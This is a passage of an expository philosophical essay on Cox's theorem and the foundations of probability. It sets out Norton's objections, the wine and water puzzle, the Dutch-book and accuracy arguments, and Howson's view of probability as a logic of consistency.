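Van Horn requires equivalent propositions to have the same plausibility, and logical truths to be certain. A reasoner who meets these requirements is logically omniscient. He notes that one can always decide equivalence in propositional logic, for example with a truth table. But a table for 100 atomic propositions has about 10³⁰ rows, and checking them at a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. For predicate logic, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every case.

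The requirement makes a theorem certain before anyone has proved it. In 1990 Fermat's Last Theorem had not been proved, although it already followed from the standard axioms of mathematics. If we extend the requirement to predicate logic, a mathematician who was sure of the axioms was not allowed to give the theorem a plausibility of 0.9, however sensible that number was. The same applies to the statement "8,633 is prime". Roughly two in five numbers of about this size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess. But 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the only permitted plausibility is 0.

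Demanding equal plausibility only for equivalences that the reasoner recognises can still require certainty about theorems. The derivations of F and S use only simple equivalences, such as regrouping and double negation, but a proof is itself a chain of simple steps. If every step preserves certainty, so does the whole chain, and a reasoner who respects each step for all propositions must be certain of the theorem.

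A person can avoid this by not assigning a plausibility to the intermediate lines of a proof that he has not yet considered. When he finds the proof, the plausibility of the theorem jumps to 1. Cox's rules do not describe this change, because each line of the proof follows from axioms that were already certain, and by the product rule, learning something already certain changes no plausibilities.

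## From a theorem to a rule of rational belief

People who cite Cox's theorem usually want a conclusion about how anyone ought to reason. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The plausibilities of a rational person satisfy certain axioms, such as the existence of F and S.
2. Any plausibilities that satisfy these axioms are probabilities on some scale.
3. Therefore, the plausibilities of a rational person are probabilities on some scale.

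A correct version of the theorem proves line 2. Line 1 is a claim about rationality, and a theorem about functions cannot prove it.

Arnborg and Sjödin's Claim 1 is that, under their assumptions, extended probability is the most general rational way to deal with uncertainty, with sets of distributions where some plausibilities cannot be compared. They add that the claim needs non-mathematical support, because "pure mathematics does not tell us anything about the world". They compare their assumptions to the principles of statistical inference, which statisticians may question when a new application turns up. They also want a common standard because engineers have trouble combining components that represent uncertainty in incompatible ways. They put the burden of proof on critics, concluding that extended probability is plausible as a universal measure of belief until someone finds an example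 that casts doubt on one of the assumptions.

Other writers state the conclusion more strongly. In *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, a review for engineers, Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026) describe Bayesian probability theory as "mathematically proven as the unique, consistent approach for inference under uncertainty". They later limit this to "certain natural assumptions" and list three in a footnote: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system agrees with classical logic when nothing is uncertain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. These three assumptions are not enough, because Halpern's twelve-outcome system satisfies all of them and no rescaling turns it into probability.

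### Norton's separate assumptions

In *Probability Disassembled* (2007), the philosopher John Norton accepts that theorems like Cox's are valid but denies that their axioms hold for every subject. He suspects that authors usually find the axioms by working backwards from probability, and that readers accept them because they already believe the conclusion. He compares these proofs to attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians expected that denying the postulate would lead to a contradiction, but it led to other geometries.

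Norton's objection to F uses a person who has only two grades for uncertain propositions, "high" for probabilities above 1/2 and "low" for those below. Two high inputs to F might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, which give the conjunction 0.81, a high grade, or 0.6 and 0.6, which give it 0.36, a low grade. So this person has no function F. A defender of Cox can reply that the two grades leave out information a careful reasoner would keep, but the grades do not contradict each other.

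Norton divides the probability calculus into four assumptions about how strongly evidence supports a proposition:

- Framework: any two degrees of support can be compared, the comparisons are transitive, and no proposition has more support than one it implies.
- Addition: if A and B exclude each other, their degrees of support determine that of "A or B", through a strictly increasing function.
- Bayes property: evidence eliminates the parts of a hypothesis that contradict it and rescales the support for what remains, through a strictly increasing function.
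- Real values: real numbers can represent the degrees of support.

Addition is the assumption that a strictly increasing G exists, and the Bayes property is a similar assumption about F. Norton shows that one can hold without the other, and argues that whether each applies to a subject depends on the facts about that subject.

If someone picks an atom at random from natural uranium, all four apply. The probability is 99.275 percent that the atom is uranium-238, 0.72 percent that it is uranium-235 and 0.0054 percent that it is uranium-234. The law of radioactive decay gives the probability of any observation for each isotope.

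Now suppose that half the atoms in a sample of an unknown radioactive element decay within an hour. The law of decay still determines how probable this result is for each possible half-life. Norton therefore keeps the Bayes property, which makes one hour the best-supported half-life. But no random process selected the element, so he sees no reason why the initial support for the half-lives should be additive. This lets him give every possible half-life the same initial support, which no probability distribution over an infinite range can do.

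In Norton's third case, a small mass rests on top of a frictionless dome of a certain shape. Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever, or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, but they give no probabilities for these outcomes. "It slides within one second" and "it slides within two seconds" are both possible, but nothing in the physics makes the second twice as probable as the first. Norton therefore uses only the three values impossible, possible and necessary.

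These values behave like the three in the horse race, so neither Addition nor the Bayes property holds. Norton is therefore proposing that the right logic for some physical systems is a calculus that Jaynes had excluded by appealing to common sense.

Norton also objects to the way the Bayes property treats explanations. If two hypotheses both imply a result that had a probability of 1/2, observing the result doubles the probability of each, even if one explains it simply and the other awkwardly. Bayesians can give the simpler explanation a higher starting probability. But the wave theory of light explains interference simply and stellar aberration (a small shift in the apparent positions of stars) awkwardly, while the particle theory does the reverse, so Bayesians cannot reward both successes with one starting probability per theory. Norton expects them to respond by adding assumptions with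 their own probabilities, which he compares to the epicycles Ptolemy added to his model of the planets. The comparison is a little unfair, because an awkward explanation often does depend on extra assumptions, and a theory that needs them makes the result less probable than a theory that implies it directly.

### A mixture of wine and water

Norton's main example of support that is not additive is a case of complete ignorance. Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, adapts a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A goblet contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water is between 0.5 and 2. The ratio of water to wine is then also between 0.5 and 2. Each ratio can be in one of three ranges of equal width:

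| | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine to water | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
| Water to wine | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |

If we have no reason to favour any range, it seems that A₁, A₂ and A₃ should each have probability 1/3, and so should B₁, B₂ and B₃. But A₁ means there is less wine than water, which is the same as "B₂ or B₃". So A₁ would have probability both 1/3 and 2/3.

Many philosophers blame the principle of indifference, which requires equal support for cases we have no grounds to distinguish. Norton regards this principle as a truism and gives up additivity instead. He argues that someone who knows nothing relevant has no reason to think any uncertain proposition better supported than its negation. If A and B exclude each other, A implies "not B", so A has no more support than "not B", which has the same support as B. By the same reasoning, B has no more support than A, so the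 two are equally supported. It follows that A₁, A₂, A₃ and every "or" of two of them have the same support. Norton calls this "completely neutral support". Certainty has the value 1, impossibility has 0, and every other proposition has the same value, I.

A Bayesian can at least respect the symmetry between wine and water by giving A₁ a probability of 1/2. One way is to spread probability evenly over the wine's share of the mixture, which is between 1/3 and 2/3. A₁, A₂ and A₃ then get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio also respects the symmetry but gives 0.5, 0.29 and 0.21. Both distributions avoid the contradiction, but the choice between them is arbitrary, and Norton argues that the evidence supports neither.

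Neutral support also has a drawback. It gives "the ratio of wine to water is between 1 and 1.5" the same value as "it is between 1 and 2". Yet anyone offered a free ticket on one of these ranges should prefer the wider one, because it pays whenever the narrower one does and sometimes when the narrower one doesn't. Norton can answer that he is describing how far evidence supports a proposition, not how people should choose tickets. But Cox's subject was reasonable expectation, and a person's expectations should presumably explain such an easy choice.

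### Replies from Arnborg and Halpern

Norton proposed selecting assumptions for each application. In his 2015 retrospective, Arnborg called this reasonable, but he thought it would take a lot of effort to find out what calculus each selection produces, and in his experience it is hard to tell what an application needs. He also complained that Norton fails to separate how people reason from how they ought to.

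That complaint applies to one of Norton's examples, a psychological experiment in which people judged that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It does not apply to his example against transitivity, which uses a proposed rule rather than an observation about people. In that example, three hypotheses score high, medium and low on three virtues such as simplicity and scope, each in a different order, and one hypothesis beats another if it scores higher on two of the three virtues. Each hypothesis then beats one rival and loses to the other. However, a rule that ranks hypotheses in a circle gives little help in choosing one.

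Arnborg defends probability mostly by its record. Bayesian methods faced harsh criticism until about 1980, and since then statisticians have adapted them to medicine, robotics, language translation and many other fields. He recommends starting with robust Bayesian analysis and modifying it if it doesn't suit an application. This is good practical advice, and Norton agrees that probability works extremely well in many fields. But this success does not show that every rational method must be probabilistic.

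Halpern ends the paper that contains his counterexample by asking what the counterexample implies about the use of probability. He answers, "Not much", because probability has many other justifications. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, he calls the assumptions that rescue the theorem "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". His doubts are about line 1 of the argument.

### Starting values, learning and decisions

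Even if someone accepts every axiom, the theorems leave most starting values open, except in Van Horn's 2017 version, where the premise determines them. In *A framework for general discrete probability calculations*, Topolnicki and Skibiński (2026) describe software that has to deal with this gap. It starts with the rules that Cox derived and turns the known probabilities a user enters into linear equations. Topolnicki and Skibiński expect users will usually supply too few equations to determine an answer.

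For example, let rain have probability 0.6, and let a train have probability 0.5 of being late if it rains. Then rain with a late train has probability 0.3, and so does rain with a punctual one. The rules do not determine how to divide the remaining 0.4, the probability of dry weather, between late and punctual trains, so the probability of a late train could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The software chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It therefore divides the 0.4 equally, which gives a late train probability 0.5.

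This step is an addition to Cox's rules. Norton points out that maximising entropy extends the principle of indifference, so it has the same difficulty with the wine and water problem. The number of starting values also grows quickly with the number of propositions. For 34 propositions there are 2³⁴ combinations of true and false, about 17 billion, and Topolnicki and Skibiński note that storing one number for each would take more than 100 gigabytes.

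Cox's axioms also contain no rule for changing beliefs over time. The value (A|B and C) is the plausibility of A on the assumption that B and C are true, and the axioms don't require someone who learns B to give A that value. Suppose that on Monday a voter gives a candidate's election a plausibility of 0.5 on the assumption that the candidate wins the nomination. On Tuesday the candidate wins it. Most Bayesians would require the voter to now give the candidate's election 0.5, by a rule called conditionalisation. But if the voter adopts a new set of plausibilities on Tuesday, with 0.9 for the candidate's election, both Monday's set and Tuesday's set can satisfy all the axioms.

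Jaynes and Van Horn avoid this problem by assuming a single function that gives the plausibility of A for every state of information. When the voter's information grows from C to "B and C", the function already gives the new plausibility of A. This amounts to conditionalisation only because the voter may not switch to a different function. Norton objects that such a starting distribution fixes the response to every possible piece of evidence in advance, so nobody can start from genuine ignorance.

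The axioms also don't determine how anyone should act. Suppose that rain has probability 0.3, carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1, and getting wet is as bad as losing $5. Maximising expected utility then means carrying the umbrella, because 0.3 × $5 = $1.50, which is more than $1. On the scale of squared probabilities, the same belief has the value 0.09, and the same calculation gives 0.09 × $5 = $0.45, which favours leaving the umbrella at home. Cox's axioms allow both scales, so anyone who multiplies losses by plausibilities needs a reason to use the probability scale, as well as a reason to average losses at all. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome would carry an umbrella however improbable rain was.

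### Bets and accuracy

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti connected belief to action from the start. In their argument, a person's degree of belief in A is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Suppose this price is 60 cents for A and 60 cents for "not A". Another person can then sell both tickets to them for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. No such combination guarantees a loss if the buyer's prices obey the rules of probability.

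Conditional beliefs correspond to tickets with a refund, and these exclude Halpern's counterexample. Someone who holds the twelve-outcome beliefs and knows that the outcome is 10, 11 or 12 will pay 60 cents for a ticket on outcome 10 that refunds its price if the outcome is 12. An ordinary ticket on outcome 10, together with three-fifths of a ticket on outcome 12, makes exactly the same payments. But this person values that package at

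(3 − δ)/19 + 3/5 × 14/19 = 3/5 − δ/19 dollars.

They will therefore buy the refundable ticket for 60 cents and sell the package for slightly less, which guarantees a loss. The loss is below 10⁻¹⁹ dollars, but the argument needs no coin tosses or other new propositions. It assumes instead that a fair price for two tickets together is the sum of their separate prices.

The accuracy argument replaces money with a measure of error. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the degree of belief in a proposition and its truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives 0.6 to both A and "not A" has a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to each reduces the total to 0.50 in both cases. In *Beyond finite additivity*, Howson recalls that de Finetti proved this test equivalent to the betting test. De Finetti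 came to prefer the Brier score because strategic considerations can affect which bets people accept.

The result depends on squaring the difference. Suppose we measure error by the difference itself, and one of three horses will win. Giving each horse 1/3 produces an error of 2/3 for the winner and 1/3 for each loser, or 4/3 in total. Giving each horse 0 breaks the rules of probability, because one of them is certain to win, but it produces a smaller total error of 1, whichever horse wins. The Brier score reverses the comparison, with 2/3 for the probabilities and 1 for the zeros. Norton argues that accuracy arguments presuppose probability in their choice of measure. Defenders of these arguments therefore need an independent reason to prefer the Brier score or a related measure.

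| | Cox | Bets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of belief | One value per proposition | One price per proposition | One number per proposition |
| Main assumption | F and S exist and behave well | Prices of tickets add up | A suitable measure of error |
| Extra propositions | Needed in most versions | Not needed | Not needed |
| Scale | Any | Probability | Probability |

All three arguments assume that a single value can represent a belief. They also assume classical logic.

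### Whether the agreement adds support

The three arguments support their shared conclusion better together than any one would alone, because they can, to some extent, fail separately. Halpern's gambler could avoid the conclusion of Cox's theorem by refusing to consider new propositions, but the betting argument would still apply. Someone who thinks betting has nothing to do with belief may still accept that F and S exist. A critic who accepts single values and classical logic therefore has to find a separate fault in each argument.

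The agreement among the three arguments adds no support to the assumptions they share. A person who thinks that no single number expresses their opinion about the wine and water can reject all three for the same reason. De Finetti's proof makes the betting argument and the accuracy argument less independent than they look, because any beliefs that fail one test must fail the other. If Norton is right that people find their premises by working backwards from probability, we should expect the arguments all to lead to probability. Measuring error by the absolute difference is at least as simple as squaring the difference, but it has not become a standard argument against probability.

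### A logic of consistency

Norton objects more generally to all such proofs. The premises of a valid deduction must be at least as strong as its conclusion. He holds that it is not a truth of logic that the rules of probability apply universally, so any premises that imply this must already contain it. Someone who wants to assume as little as possible would do better to assume the rules directly. Norton also describes a regress in which each defence of a premise needs its own defence. For example, Cox supported the use of real numbers with little more than an analogy to the pitch of a staircase. Jaynes argued that a robot's brain would need them, and later added a further argument in an appendix.

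Norton is right about the logic, but a proof can still change someone's mind. Many people would agree that F exists and is strictly increasing before they had any view about the product rule, and they learn from the theorem what they have committed themselves to. Norton calls this a psychological gain, and it is also how valid arguments ordinarily persuade people.

His objection also depends on what the rules of probability are for. He treats them as a logic of induction, which must restrict what can happen in the world more than logical consistency does, whereas Howson treats them as rules of consistency. In *Logic with numbers*, Howson (2007) interprets the axioms as constraints on fair betting quotients, which are prices like Ramsey's for a $1 ticket. He defines consistency and consequence for them by analogy with deductive logic, without using a theory of utility. De Finetti had often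 called such constraints logical, but according to Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, de Finetti never related them to the deductive notion of consistency.

In the train example, assigning probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to a late train if it rains is consistent, because some probability distribution has both values. Every such distribution gives rain with a late train a probability of 0.3, so that value follows from the other two. Assigning the late train an overall probability of 0.8 would be inconsistent with them. These constraints apply only to the assigned probabilities and don't restrict the weather or the trains.

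Cox's axioms can be read in the same way, as conditions for a set of plausibilities to be consistent with one another. The gaps in his theorem then look less like defects, because deductive logic has similar gaps. It does not supply the premises of an argument, and someone who believed A yesterday can believe "not A" today without contradicting themselves.

But Howson's approach still needs fair prices, and Norton denies that there are any in the wine and water case. A person with completely neutral support regards A₁ and "not A₁" as equally well supported. If they had a fair price for A₁, it would be that of an even bet, as would their prices for A₂ and A₃. With $1 at stake on each, they would win one bet and lose two, for a certain loss of $1. Norton concludes that this person should refuse to bet, not that their assessment of the evidence is irrational. A logic of consistency can allow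 this refusal. Deductive logic does not require an opinion about every statement, and Howson's rules, if applied only to the prices a person actually has, would not require a price for every ticket.
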